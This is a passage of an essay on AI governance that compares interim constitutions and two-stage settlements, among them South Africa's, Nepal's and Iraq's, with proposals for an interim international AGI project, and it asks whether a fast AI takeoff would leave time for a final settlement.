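# Does Fast AI Progress Leave Time for a Two-Stage Political Settlement?

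## What is a two-stage settlement, and why propose one for advanced AI?

A two-stage settlement is a political agreement reached in two steps. The parties first adopt temporary rules for governing together and for writing the permanent rules. Then, under those temporary rules, they negotiate a settlement meant to last. Countries leaving civil war or authoritarian rule have often done this, with an interim constitution as the first step. Some researchers now propose the same sequence for advanced AI, with a provisional arrangement to govern the first very powerful systems and final terms some years later. Timing is a problem for this proposal because second stages have often taken years, while some forecasts allow only months between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far surpasses them.

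### Interim constitutions

Zulueta-Fülscher (2015), in *Interim Constitutions*, a policy paper for the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, defines an interim constitution as one that has supreme legal force for a limited time and provides for a process to produce its successor.

An interim constitution differs from a peace agreement because it is supreme law. A peace agreement lasts only as long as the parties consent to it, perhaps under pressure from an outside guarantor, whereas courts can in principle enforce an interim constitution against a party that has changed its mind. This advantage shrinks where courts and armies are weak, and Zulueta-Fülscher concedes that interim constitutions also depend on the parties' willingness to comply. The time limit is unusual, since people normally write constitutions to last. Ginsburg and Alston (2017), in *Playing for constitutional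 time*, class interim constitutions among the devices drafters use to put an end date on a supposedly lasting form. The makers of a "final" constitution expect it to stand indefinitely, though they may well amend it.

Zulueta-Fülscher counted 30 interim constitutions between 1990 and 2015, 20 of them in countries affected by conflict. Their main use is to gain time, since rivals who cannot yet agree on fundamentals can sometimes agree to keep arguing under common rules. A first stage can work without supreme legal force. Mauritania in 2009 and Mali in 2012–13 ran their transitions under interim arrangements subordinate to an existing constitution. A treaty between states could also serve as a first stage.

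### South Africa, 1993 to 1997

South Africa's transition from apartheid shows how a two-stage settlement works. In February 1990 the government announced that it was willing to negotiate with the liberation movements, but the talks later nearly collapsed over who should write the new constitution. The Constitutional Court of South Africa described the two positions in *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996). The outgoing government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power, but they wanted to help shape the framework under which the majority would rule. The liberation movements held that only elected representatives could write a constitution, and that nobody in the negotiations, themselves included, had that mandate.

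The negotiators' solution was what the Court called a "programmed two-stage transition". They would agree on an interim constitution, and a coalition would govern under it. Voters would elect a legislature, which would also serve as a Constitutional Assembly and write the final text by a set date. That text would have to comply with principles the negotiators had agreed on beforehand, and an independent court would decide whether it did. This gave the minority parties guarantees while letting the liberation movements have the constitution written by an elected body.

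The parties signed the interim constitution on 17 November 1993, and the white-dominated Parliament approved it on 22 December, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database. Enacted as the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), it received assent on 25 January 1994 and came into force on 27 April, the day of the country's first non-racial election. Section 4 made it the supreme law of the Republic.

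A schedule to the interim constitution listed 34 Constitutional Principles that would bind the final text. Many were general, such as regular elections with universal adult suffrage, entrenched fundamental rights, a separation of powers, and special majorities for constitutional amendments. Others protected particular bargains. One barred the drafters from giving the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution. Another kept the power-sharing cabinet in place until 30 April 1999, regardless of what the elected assembly wanted. Section 74 prohibited amendments to the Principles and to the Court's role in checking compliance with them. The negotiators had therefore set the outer limits of the second stage before anyone voted.

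The assembly had two years from the first sitting of the new National Assembly to pass a text with the support of two-thirds of its members. The interim constitution also set out what would happen if it failed, so any party tempted to stall could see the consequences in advance. If a draft won only a simple majority, a panel of constitutional experts would have 30 days to propose amendments that might win over the others. If that did not work, the assembly could approve a text by simple majority and, once the Court had certified it, the President would put it to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent of the vote. If the referendum failed, or the assembly approved no text by the deadline, the President would dissolve Parliament, and a newly elected assembly would have one year to pass a text with a lower threshold of 60 per cent.

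The assembly never had to use these fallbacks. Its deadline was 8 May 1996, according to the timeline in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Constitutional democracy 1994 onwards*. A week earlier, the parties still had not agreed on property, education or labour, and the trade union federation Cosatu had just held a national strike, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to the Constitutional Assembly*. The assembly adopted the text on the day of the deadline, with about 86 per cent of its members in favour.

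After nine days of hearings in July, the Court refused on 6 September to certify the text. The judges found that it met the overwhelming majority of the requirements but failed several others. It lacked the special amendment procedures that the Principles demanded and did not properly entrench fundamental rights. It did too little to protect the independence of the Public Service Commission, and its framework for local government lacked detail. The judges called the question of provincial powers the most difficult in the case. They compared the powers in the two constitutions one by one, from policing to gambling taxes, and found that the provinces' powers had been substantially reduced.

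The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, five weeks after the refusal. The Court heard objections again from 18 to 20 November and certified the new version on 4 December. In its second judgment, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), it found that the provinces still had less power than before, but no longer substantially less. President Nelson Mandela signed the constitution on 10 December, although the heading of the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) gives 16 December as the date of assent. The constitution came into force on 4 February 1997.

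South Africa's interim constitution governed for two years and nine months. Certification took almost seven months of that, including the court's refusal and the revisions that followed. The whole process, from the opening of talks, took seven years. South Africa is also a favorable example, because the assembly obeyed the court's ruling and the parties took the deadline seriously. Other second stages have lasted a decade, or had still produced nothing when Zulueta-Fülscher counted them.

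### Forethought's proposals for AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no single agreed definition. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a demanding one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. It could start decades from now and still be over in a year. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Lock-in is an outcome that becomes very hard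 or impossible to reverse.

The idea of an interim stage appears in a companion note published the same day in January, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). It starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It argues that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should want governments rather than a company to lead the project, and several democratic countries to share control of it under an "explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement", with definitive arrangements to follow. The precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite-communications body, whose members committed to renegotiating its structure after a certain number of years. Forethought says it holds these implications weakly, and claims only that the scenario makes them more desirable than they would otherwise be.

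MacAskill's note turns the idea into a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The organisation would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain. It would contract one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the organisation. Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other founders together. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds.

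In the preamble, MacAskill describes the treaty as "the basis of an interim arrangement". The members would have to replace it with definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, and by 2045 at the latest. If AGI arrived after 2040, they would have less than five years, and if it arrived in 2044, only one. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The length of the first stage would then depend on a judgement that some members might have reason to hurry or delay. South Africa's two years, by contrast, ran from the first sitting of a parliament, a date that nobody could dispute.

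By Zulueta-Fülscher's criteria, the draft has a clear time limit. It is harder to say whether it has supreme force, because a treaty has no national court system to enforce it. MacAskill relies partly on physical control instead. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

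The least developed part of MacAskill's proposal is how to replace the first settlement, for which he sets a date but no procedure. He names no body to write the definitive arrangements and no principles to bind that body. He also has no counterpart to the South African referendum, dissolution and second assembly if the date passes without agreement. Amendments to the treaty would need two-thirds of the votes, so if the definitive arrangements counted as an amendment, the United States could block them alone, because everyone else together would have at most 48 per cent. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and published them so that others could criticise and improve them. But the omission matters, because South Africa relied heavily on its procedure to get from one stage to the next.

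### The argument for waiting

Forethought argues for postponing the final terms because designing the ideal world government for a time after AGI is very hard, and people will do it much better once they have thought about it longer, with AGI and superintelligence to help them. Negotiators who fix the terms today would do so without that help and without having seen the world the terms are for.

*AGI and World Government* proposes fixing each country's share of the vote. After AGI, a population could grow very fast through digital citizens, or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers, and under one person, one vote the fastest-growing country could take control. The paper also proposes weighting the shares, so that around a hundred small countries do not each get at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. But weights that match populations at the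 start could end up wildly out of proportion if nobody may change them, a tension the paper acknowledges. Such a rule is tolerable for five years but poor for a century. Negotiators who know they will revisit it can accept it without having solved this problem.

Avoiding lock-in "where possible" is also one of MacAskill's stated aims for the project, but it comes last of five, listed in approximately descending order of importance. Political feasibility comes first, and at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development comes second. This order suggests that keeping the arrangement temporary might be among the first aims dropped under pressure.

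South Africa's negotiators put off the final constitution until 1996 because they lacked an electoral mandate and the minority parties wanted assurances before they handed power to the majority. Since they weren't waiting to learn more about constitutions, they could write down 34 principles in advance and leave the rest to an elected assembly. Forethought's argument favors fixing less in advance, since the more people expect to learn in the interval, the less sense it makes to bind themselves beforehand. But binding limits persuaded the weaker side in South Africa to accept a first stage at all, and countries outside the leading AI power might well ask for the same. How much to fix at the outset is probably the hardest design choice in these proposals, and neither note resolves it.

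The AI systems that advise on the second stage would presumably belong to the project, and Forethought expects that, by default, the project's governing board would have final say over the document that sets out how they should behave. The board would then be deciding whether to end its own authority with advice from a system whose rules it controls. MacAskill partly addresses this by making the constraints on that document a major decision, and he suggests that they should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

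### The timing problem

Waiting helps only if the parties can still bargain when the wait is over. MacAskill's five years would begin when AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than people. A takeoff begins when AI reaches roughly human level at research, which could well happen earlier, so superintelligence might exist before the five years had started. As an example of what political leaders would have to take seriously in an intelligence explosion, he mentions algorithms becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year. When he explains why the project needs a monopoly, he puts great weight on being able to halt development, even if each pause lasted only a few months, yet the treaty allows years for the final terms.

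The important quantity is the settlement window, the time between the start of takeoff and the point at which some parties can no longer affect the outcome. A five-year window would hold South Africa's entire interim period with more than two years to spare. A four-month window would have taken South Africa only to September 1994, when its Constitutional Assembly was still setting up the committees that would collect the parties' views.

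## How long have second stages taken?

Researchers have timed constitution-making in two ways, and the results differ by years because they measure different periods. Zulueta-Fülscher recorded the years in which each of the 30 interim constitutions in the 2015 count was in force. This covers the whole first stage, from when the temporary rules took effect until other rules replaced them. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) timed the making of constitutions in general, whether or not an interim one came first.

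### Two clocks

Ginsburg and his co-authors drew a random sample of 150 from the 806 national constitutions they had counted since 1789, and could date the beginning and end of the process for 148 of them. They measured from when a government announced that it would have a new constitution written and named the body that would do it, until the constitution was promulgated. Where they found no such announcement, they started from the next best date, such as the election or first meeting of the drafting body, or the coup that led to the new constitution. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 months and a standard deviation of 22 months, so most constitutions came fairly quickly and a few took many years.

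South Africa's final constitution took about 31 months from the election of April 1994 to Mandela's signature, three times the median. The median is so much shorter partly because many constitutions needed little bargaining. In a larger sample of 460, Ginsburg and colleagues found that about a fifth came from an executive acting alone or with only a referendum to approve the text. A ruler who doesn't need anyone's agreement can finish in weeks. Interim constitutions usually come from rivals who need each other's agreement, although some of the 30 followed coups.

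According to Zulueta-Fülscher, the interim constitutions that had ended by 2015 lasted 3.5 years on average, ranging from about one year to ten. Eighteen of the 30 had led to a final constitution. The policy paper says that a majority reached one swiftly, within one or two years, but its own list includes only seven that did: Egypt, Iraq, Lithuania, Madagascar, Thailand, Togo and Ukraine. Afghanistan, Chad, Ethiopia, Poland and South Africa took up to five years. Albania, Burundi, Kosovo and Nepal took up to eight, and Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took ten or more.

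Congo adopted a transitional constitution in 1994 and had no permanent one until 2006. Burundi and Congo would both look faster if we counted only from the last interim text, which lasted three or four years in each country, but the longer figure is the one that matters to a party waiting for final terms.

### The unfinished cases

The other 12 interim constitutions had not produced a final one by September 2015. Nine were still in force, and Congo, Burundi and Somalia had each replaced one with another interim text. An average that leaves out the nine makes second stages look faster than they were, because slow processes are more likely to be unfinished when someone counts. The nine had already lasted nearly six years on average, though Eritrea's 23 years account for much of that.

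Of the 30 interim constitutions, 18 led to a final one, seven of them within about two years. Those seven are 39 per cent of the 18 but 23 per cent of all 30. The 23 per cent figure is slightly too low, because two of the texts dated from 2014 and had not yet had two years, and because the three that were replaced by another interim text belong to processes that appear elsewhere in the list.

The sample of 148 constitutions has the same bias, because Ginsburg and his co-authors drew it only from constitutions that had been promulgated. They mention that Myanmar's military government took 17 years to produce its 2008 constitution, but their sample covers only constitutions promulgated up to 2005. International IDEA's *Database on Constitution-Building Processes in Fragile Settings* likewise includes a case only once it has ended with a new, amended or restored constitution.

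Constitutional reforms often go unfinished. *How Constitution-Making Fails and What We Can Learn from It* (Zulueta-Fülscher 2023) estimates that about 20 large-scale constitutional reforms are under way in any given year, but found only eight new or fundamentally amended constitutions between 2018 and 2023, all from unilateral processes. Some of the other reforms may still succeed, but the count suggests that negotiated constitutions are rarely finished on schedule.

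### What became of the nine

Two of the nine texts soon led to permanent constitutions. The Central African Republic brought one into force in March 2016 and Thailand in April 2017, each about two years and eight months after the interim text. Burkina Faso's transition ended with elections in late 2015 and no new constitution, so its 1991 constitution remained in force.

Sudan's interim constitution of 2005 set a six-year deadline and was still being amended in 2017. In August 2019, after the fall of President Omar al-Bashir, the army and the civilian opposition signed a new constitutional declaration, according to a headline on *Interim Arrangements*, a news page on International IDEA's ConstitutionNet. This in effect restarted the first stage. Sudan still had no permanent constitution in 2023, when war broke out between the army and a rival paramilitary force.

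The remaining five had no settled outcome by then. Eritrea ratified a constitution in 1997, but its government has never put it into effect. In Yemen, the drafters handed their text to the president on 3 January 2015, and the Houthi movement responded by taking over the capital. Nobody adopted the draft. Libya's elected drafting assembly had less than four months to finish but took more than three years to approve a text, and the country had still not voted on it in 2023. Somalia replaced its 2004 charter in 2012 with a document that left key parts of the federal system blank, so its leaders adopted it as provisional. South Sudan's leaders were still extending the period for forming a transitional government in late 2019, eight years after the transitional constitution.

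With these outcomes, we can follow every case for at least five years. The table counts the successive interim texts in Burundi, Congo and Somalia as one process per country, which leaves 27 cases. Durations are approximate because the list mostly gives only years.

| Cases counted | Final constitution within about two years | Within about five years |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 interim constitutions that had led to a final one by 2015 | 7 (39%) | 12 (67%) |
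| All 30 interim constitutions, as they stood in 2015 | 7 (23%) | 12 (40%) |
| The 27 separate processes, each followed for at least five years | 7 (26%) | 14 (52%) |

The last row is the best estimate of how long a country that adopts an interim constitution should expect to wait for a final one. About a quarter of the countries had a final constitution within two years, and about half within five. South Africa was in the faster half. The sample is small and most of the countries were poor or at war, so these percentages can't be used as odds for a treaty among rich democracies. They do show that planners should not treat a two-year second stage as normal.

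### Nepal, 2007 to 2015

In Nepal, the second stage overran but did not collapse. A ten-year war between Maoist insurgents and the state ended with a peace accord in November 2006, and an interim constitution followed on 15 January 2007. Voters were due to elect a 601-member Constituent Assembly that June but did not do so until April 2008. The assembly then had two years to write the permanent constitution.

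The hardest question was how to divide the country into provinces. The Maoists had wanted the interim constitution to guarantee a federal state, but the main parliamentary parties refused. According to Ludsin (2011), a law-journal study of peacemaking and constitution drafting, they compromised on a clause that promised to end the "centralized and unitary" state without mentioning federalism. The Maoists thought the clause implied federalism clearly enough and signed the peace accord. Protests in the southern plains soon forced the politicians to add an explicit guarantee, one of at least five amendments by 2011. Ludsin sees this flexibility as an advantage of interim constitutions, since unmet demands might have restarted the war. But the guarantee didn't settle how many provinces there would be or where their borders would run.

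The assembly inherited that dispute. The Maoists and parties representing the Madhesi, a historically marginalised group, wanted between 10 and 14 provinces, drawn mainly around identity. The Nepali Congress and the more moderate communist party wanted at most six, drawn for economic and administrative viability. Neither side had the two-thirds majority it needed. The interim constitution allowed one extension of up to six months, but the parties extended the deadline four times, until the Supreme Court ended the assembly in May 2012.

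The interim constitution did not provide for a second assembly, and without an assembly nobody could lawfully amend it to create one. South Africa's negotiators had written a fallback for this situation, but Nepal's parties had to improvise. They agreed on a technocratic government under the Chief Justice, which held new elections in November 2013. The second assembly missed its own deadline in February 2015. In April an earthquake killed thousands of people, and the Maoists then joined the two larger parties in backing a text. The constitution came into force on 20 September 2015, more than five years after the original deadline and eight years and eight months after the interim constitution.

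The peace held throughout, a considerable achievement for a first stage. But the wait changed who could shape the result. The Maoists fell to third place in the 2013 election, and the constitution they eventually accepted created seven provinces, close to the number their opponents had wanted. The Madhesi rejected the division, as did the Janajati, Nepal's indigenous peoples. Both groups could probably have got better terms in 2008, when the Maoists were stronger.

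### Why second stages run late

Ludsin, as summarised by Zulueta-Fülscher, gives three reasons why interim periods drag on. A rushed process leaves the parties no time to cool down and negotiate. One or more of them may refuse to compromise, perhaps because they gain more by stalling. And those who control the drafting may be unwilling to give up that power to the wider population. Zulueta-Fülscher adds a fourth reason, the weakness of the institutions meant to enforce the parties' agreements.

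On the first reason, Ludsin argues that former enemies need to build trust before they can settle permanent questions, and that a timetable which ignores this invites deadlock or a bad text. The evidence for giving them longer is mixed. Nepal's parties had years and still needed a disaster to bring them together. Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) cautions more generally that extra time doesn't necessarily produce more consensus and can let a group hold the process hostage.

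Stalling is easier to explain. In *Interim Governance Arrangements in Post-Conflict and Fragile Settings*, an International IDEA report on temporary governments of all kinds, Forster (2020) points out that interim office gives people state resources, international funds and the means to reward supporters, so many interim leaders have little reason to move to the next step. Some extend the transition, and others use their position to win the election that ends it. Parties out of office may also stall if they expect to have a stronger bargaining position later.

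Delay also leads to further delay, because the longer a conflict and its negotiations last, the more likely it is that old parties split and new ones appear, each with its own demands and perhaps its own veto. Libya is the clearest example. The congress elected in 2012 contained more than 20 newly formed parties and alliances. Two years later, some of its members refused to recognise the next parliamentary election, and the country ended up with two parliaments and two governments at war. The constitutional drafting assembly, also elected in 2014, was made up mostly of independents who only loosely represented the main factions. The constitution it eventually produced met none of the warring parties' demands, and they ignored it.

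Drafting seems to have caused little of the delay in the worst cases. Libya and Yemen both had complete drafts, and in Nepal the parties knew for years which question divided them. All three countries lacked agreement among the people who could block the result.

Timetables rarely allow for this. According to Forster, negotiators usually give transitions 12 to 24 months, which is often too short for the work required. Foreign backers prefer short transitions because they cost less and fit funding cycles, and an unelected government loses legitimacy the longer it stays. About a third of the interim constitutions in Zulueta-Fülscher's list set no deadline. The others allowed anything from a few months to six years, and about a fifth of the deadlines were missed. Chad, Congo, Libya, Nepal and Yemen all missed theirs, and only Nepal avoided continued or renewed conflict. The missed deadlines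 may not have caused the fighting, since war also makes it hard to write a constitution.

### Interim constitutions since 2015

Several countries besides Sudan have adopted interim constitutions since Zulueta-Fülscher made the list, many of them after military takeovers. Soldiers in Gabon seized power in August 2023 and issued a transitional charter. Voters approved a permanent constitution in November 2024, less than 15 months after the coup. Chad's military council promised an 18-month transition in April 2021, extended it by up to two years, and held its constitutional referendum in December 2023. In both countries the people who had taken power largely controlled the process, so neither is much evidence of how fast rivals can reach a settlement.

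The outcome in Syria is less settled. On 13 March 2025, three months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, signed a constitutional declaration that sets a five-year transition, during which the country is to prepare a permanent constitution. That is more than double the upper end of the range that Forster describes as usual, and the same length that MacAskill's draft treaty allows after AGI. It is also close to the median for the 27 earlier processes, so as a forecast it is more realistic than most. But it also lets an unelected president govern until 2030 under rules he signed himself, and gives him years to strengthen his position before anyone negotiates the permanent ones.

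## What is lost when constitution-making is rushed?

Negotiators with only months for a second stage would have to cut parts of the process, and the loss would depend on which parts they cut. Ginsburg and colleagues recommend a scheme by the Princeton political scientist Jennifer Widner, who divides constitution-making into five stages: drafting, consultation, deliberation, adoption and ratification. Some of these are much easier to hurry than others.

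### What sets the pace

Constitution-writers borrow heavily from other countries' texts, and a few officials can produce a workable draft in days. The process takes longer if the country first has to elect the drafters.

Consultation can go only as fast as people can read a draft, meet and reply, and drafters can deal with the replies. Brazilians reportedly sent 64,000 proposals to the assembly that wrote their 1988 constitution. AI might speed up sorting proposals, but people would still need time to work out what they thought.

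Deliberation has no fixed length because it continues until everyone who can block the text stops doing so. Each extra party with a veto adds to the bargaining, and open sessions make concessions harder because delegates want to look firm in front of their supporters. The political theorist Jon Elster therefore recommends an hourglass-shaped process, with public hearings at the start, private negotiation in the middle and a public vote at the end. Negotiating in private may save time without excluding the public from the whole process.

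Adoption takes a day once enough delegates agree to meet the voting threshold. Ratification depends on how long voters get to study the text. Ratification also affects the earlier stages, because drafters who know that voters might reject their text have a reason to write one they will accept. Elster calls this a downstream constraint. It disappears if the vote is a formality, so rushing ratification can make the draft worse even if the drafters had plenty of time to write it.

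### Japan in 1946 and Romania in 1938

A small group of American occupation officials wrote the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in a little over a week. Elections, a parliamentary debate and the emperor's approval followed, and the whole process took eight months. The constitution is still in force. Ginsburg and colleagues treat Japan as an anomaly, because among democracies, constitutions tend to last longer when the public helps adopt them.

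Not all imposed constitutions have lasted as long as Japan's. Ginsburg and others surveyed 42 constitutions adopted during or shortly after foreign occupation and found that they had shorter lives on average than other constitutions, but the difference disappeared after controlling for other factors. The Americans could move quickly in Japan because nobody there could stop them, so parties who need each other's consent can't do the same.

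Romania's constitution of 1938 may hold the record for speed. A new cabinet took office on 12 February and announced that it would appoint a drafting commission. The text came out on 21 February, Romanians voted on it on 24 February, and the king promulgated it on 27 February. The whole process took 15 days and established a brief royal dictatorship. The public formally ratified the text, but people had to declare their votes aloud under a state of siege, so the referendum could hardly constrain those in power.

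Ginsburg and colleagues suggest, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, that very fast and very slow processes both tend to occur in non-democracies. A fast process ends before the public and civic groups can organise, and a very slow one outlasts their attention.

### Iraq in 2005

Iraq is the most relevant case for two-stage settlements because its rushed process was itself a second stage. The interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law, gave the assembly elected on 30 January 2005 six and a half months, until 15 August, to complete a draft of the permanent constitution. The assembly could have another six months if it asked by 1 August.

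Morrow (2005), in *Iraq's Constitutional Process II*, describes how the assembly spent that time. Morrow worked with the negotiators in Baghdad that summer for the United States Institute of Peace, a federal body. Sunni Arabs made up perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of Iraqis and had traditionally run the state. Many of them boycotted the election, and insurgents frightened others away from the polls, so Sunni Arabs won only 17 of the 275 seats. On 10 May the assembly appointed a drafting committee of 55 with no Sunni Arab representation. In June it decided to add some, and they first attended on 8 July. An assassin killed one of them on 19 July, and the others stayed away for six days. On 8 August the negotiations moved from the committee to private meetings of Kurdish and Shia party leaders, who often left the Sunni Arabs out. Sunni Arabs, Shia and Kurds, the country's three largest groups, had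 all been on the committee for one of the six and a half months.

The committee's chairman wanted to use the six-month extension, and senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators agreed with him, but the US government pressed for the August date. Morrow argues that the Americans increasingly linked a permanent constitution to success in Iraq and a plausible way out of it. The assembly let the date for requesting the extension pass, then missed the August deadline. It amended the interim constitution to give itself another week, took three more days, and then dropped the limit altogether. The draft arrived on 28 August, 13 days late. The delay exposed the assembly to charges of illegality because, as the current-affairs website openDemocracy pointed out, the interim constitution provided for a six-month extension but not for a one-week one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Extend Deadline for Constitution*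 reports that the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said the delay was legal.

The public had even less time. The assembly's outreach unit had at most eight weeks to talk to citizens, and could not report their views to the committee before the deadline. In the October referendum, a two-thirds "no" vote in any three of Iraq's 18 governorates would have defeated the constitution. About 97 per cent of voters in Anbar and 82 per cent in Salahaddin voted no, but only 55 per cent did in Ninevah, so it passed. The largest Sunni bloc had lacked time to negotiate before the vote, and had backed the text in return for a promise that the new parliament would review it. A review committee was later formed but made slow progress, and the other parties had little reason to hurry once the constitution was in force.

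Morrow thinks the assembly was wrong to refuse an extension. With more time, he argues, Sunni Arabs might have gained confidence in a federal Iraq, the less experienced negotiators might have caught up, and United Nations mediators could have done more. He knew the negotiators, but nobody can test his judgement. The main argument against his view is that the parties had already been deadlocked for more than a month on questions such as the role of Islamic law, and six more months might have brought only more deadlock, as several years did in Nepal. But Iraq's Sunni Arabs had joined the talks only five weeks before the deadline, so the deadlock is weak evidence of what longer talks would have achieved.

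Iraq's constitution is still in force, so haste did not make it short-lived, but one of the country's three main groups mostly voted against it. Iraq fell into sectarian civil war the year after the vote, though the insurgency had begun well before the drafting. *Interim Constitutions after Civil War* (Wiendel Rasmussen, 2016), a master's thesis, compares Iraq with Rwanda and looks at 11 post-conflict countries with interim constitutions. It concludes that a longer interval between the war and the final text can make the process more inclusive, though evidence from 11 countries is suggestive at most.

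### Egypt in 2012, and Tunisia's extra year

Egyptians wrote their 2012 constitution in eight months, as long as the Japanese process took and a little less than the median of ten months. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, compares it with Tunisia's 2014 constitution, which took 24 months. The two countries had similar starting points. Popular uprisings had overthrown both governments in early 2011, an Islamist party was the largest in each new parliament with just over 40 per cent of the seats, and Islamists and secularists deeply distrusted each other.

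In April 2012 an Egyptian court dissolved the country's first constituent assembly because members of parliament had given themselves half the seats. Its replacement had less than six months to write the constitution. The chairman sometimes banned live broadcasts, and an attempt to collect suggestions online failed. In November President Mohamed Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, issued a decree that concentrated power in his hands until voters had ratified the constitution and elected a new parliament. After 29 of the assembly's 100 members had resigned, the rest approved the text on 30 November amid mass protests. Voters ratified it, but in July 2013 the army overthrew Morsi and suspended the constitution.

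Tunisia's assembly had also planned to finish within a year. It published three drafts and discussed the first with more than 300 representatives of civic groups over two days. Its members then held 44 meetings with citizens, who made more than 2,500 suggestions. This consultation did not settle the dispute, because the third draft ignored the suggestions from the public and the secularists. Protests followed, and Ennahda, the Islamist party, agreed to a commission with members from every side to decide the controversial points. After assassins killed two secular politicians, four civic organisations, including the trade union federation and the bar association, brokered a way out of the deadlock.

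The extra year gave Tunisia's protesters and mediators time to act. Ennahda also saw the Egyptian army remove the Muslim Brotherhood, which may have made compromise look safer than trying to win outright. If the Tunisians had finished on schedule, they would have settled before that happened. Their constitution had stronger guarantees for judges than Egypt's and lasted eight years, until President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022. Neither country got a durable settlement, but Japan got one in eight months, the same time Egypt took.

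### Studies of many constitutions

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, studied all 138 new constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They scored the drafting, debate and ratification of each constitution separately, giving a stage 0 if a small elite controlled it, 1 if control was mixed and 2 if the public had real influence. The average total was 2.5 out of 6. They compared these scores with standard ratings of how democratic each country was up to ten years later.

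Countries with more public participation in constitution-making became more democratic, even after the researchers allowed for income, population, ethnic diversity, foreign aid and natural resources. Of the stages they examined, only drafting made a statistically significant difference. Countries that opened up their drafting scored about 2.2 points higher soon afterwards on Polity, a scale from −10 to +10, than those where an elite wrote the text. Democracy improved in 82 per cent of the countries with open drafting, against 45 per cent of those that involved the public only later. If this is right, a referendum can't make up for excluding the public from drafting, so having a few experts write a text for the public to approve might save time but would lose the democratic benefit. But only 17 of the cases had open drafting, so the main finding is based on a small group.

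Of these studies, only Aydin-Cakir's measures time. It covers the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, adopted between 1945 and 2018, and counts the months from the election, appointment or first meeting of the drafting body until parliament approved the text. The outcome is the number of protections for judges in the text, from 0 to 6, such as limits on removing them or cutting their pay. Each extra month raised the odds of a higher score by about 3 per cent, or nearly 50 per cent over a year. For a hypothetical country with average characteristics, an executive in charge of the process and a referendum at the end, the estimated probability of strong protections rose from 24 per cent for a one-month process to almost 60 per cent for a five-year one.

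These are protections on paper, and Tunisia's did not stop Saied. The sample includes only each country's latest constitution, so it leaves out texts that failed and were replaced, such as Egypt's of 2012. More importantly, Aydin-Cakir uses duration as a measure of how evenly power is spread among the parties and the public, since evenly matched sides take longer to agree and have more reason to want independent courts. On that account, if a dominant ruler spent an extra year on the same text, the delay itself would add little protection.

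*Constitutional Drafting Processes and Constitutional Success* (Chilton, Mungan and Versteeg, 2025), a University of Chicago working paper, argues from a mathematical model, with no data on actual constitutions, that inclusive processes can lower the chance of success. In the model, representatives of several interest groups each decide how much protection to demand for their own issue. More protection makes a successful constitution more valuable to them, but beyond a certain point it also makes success less likely. Each group counts the full benefit of its own clause but ignores most of the risk that the clause creates for everyone else, so together they ask for too much. As the number of groups grows, each one asks for less, but the total still rises and the chance of success falls. Optimism about the outcome makes this worse.

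The model does not include time, but it implies that negotiators may be less likely to succeed if they use extra time only to bring in more groups with more demands. It also leaves out the effects of resistance by excluded groups, which mattered greatly in Iraq and Egypt.

### Why the effect of time is hard to isolate

Widner built a dataset of 195 constitution-making processes between 1975 and 2002, but in *Constitution Writing in Post-Conflict Settings* she calls it "devilishly difficult" to show that procedure made the difference in any of them. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, she found that violence had fallen five years after ratification in about 42 per cent of cases where voters had elected the main deliberative body, compared with 24 per cent where the executive had appointed it. But countries that can hold a credible election are probably already calmer, so the election may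 not explain the difference.

It is also hard to separate the effects of haste from those of exclusion. If a ruler shuts rivals out and finishes quickly, and the constitution then turns out undemocratic or collapses, the exclusion may be to blame. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to address reverse causation by controlling for how democratic each country already was, and by using the number of major strikes in the previous three years to predict participation. The second method works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through the way the constitution is written, which is hard to believe because a strike wave can bring down a government directly. They also measured who took part, not how long the process took, and a fast process can be open or closed.

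To separate the effects of haste from those of exclusion, researchers would need countries whose deadlines came from outside, for reasons unrelated to who held power. Iraq comes closest, because its leading negotiators were willing to take longer but a foreign government persuaded them not to. A fast AI takeoff would also impose a deadline from outside, perhaps on parties who sincerely wanted to include everyone. They might lose less by hurrying than Romanians did in 1938, when the government hurried to avoid opposition. They would still have to fit in consultation and deliberation, the two stages that Iraq's assembly cut short.

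## How long might an AI takeoff last?

The time available for a second stage depends far more on how long the takeoff lasts than on when it starts. An early start mainly leaves people less time to agree on a first stage.

### The date and the length

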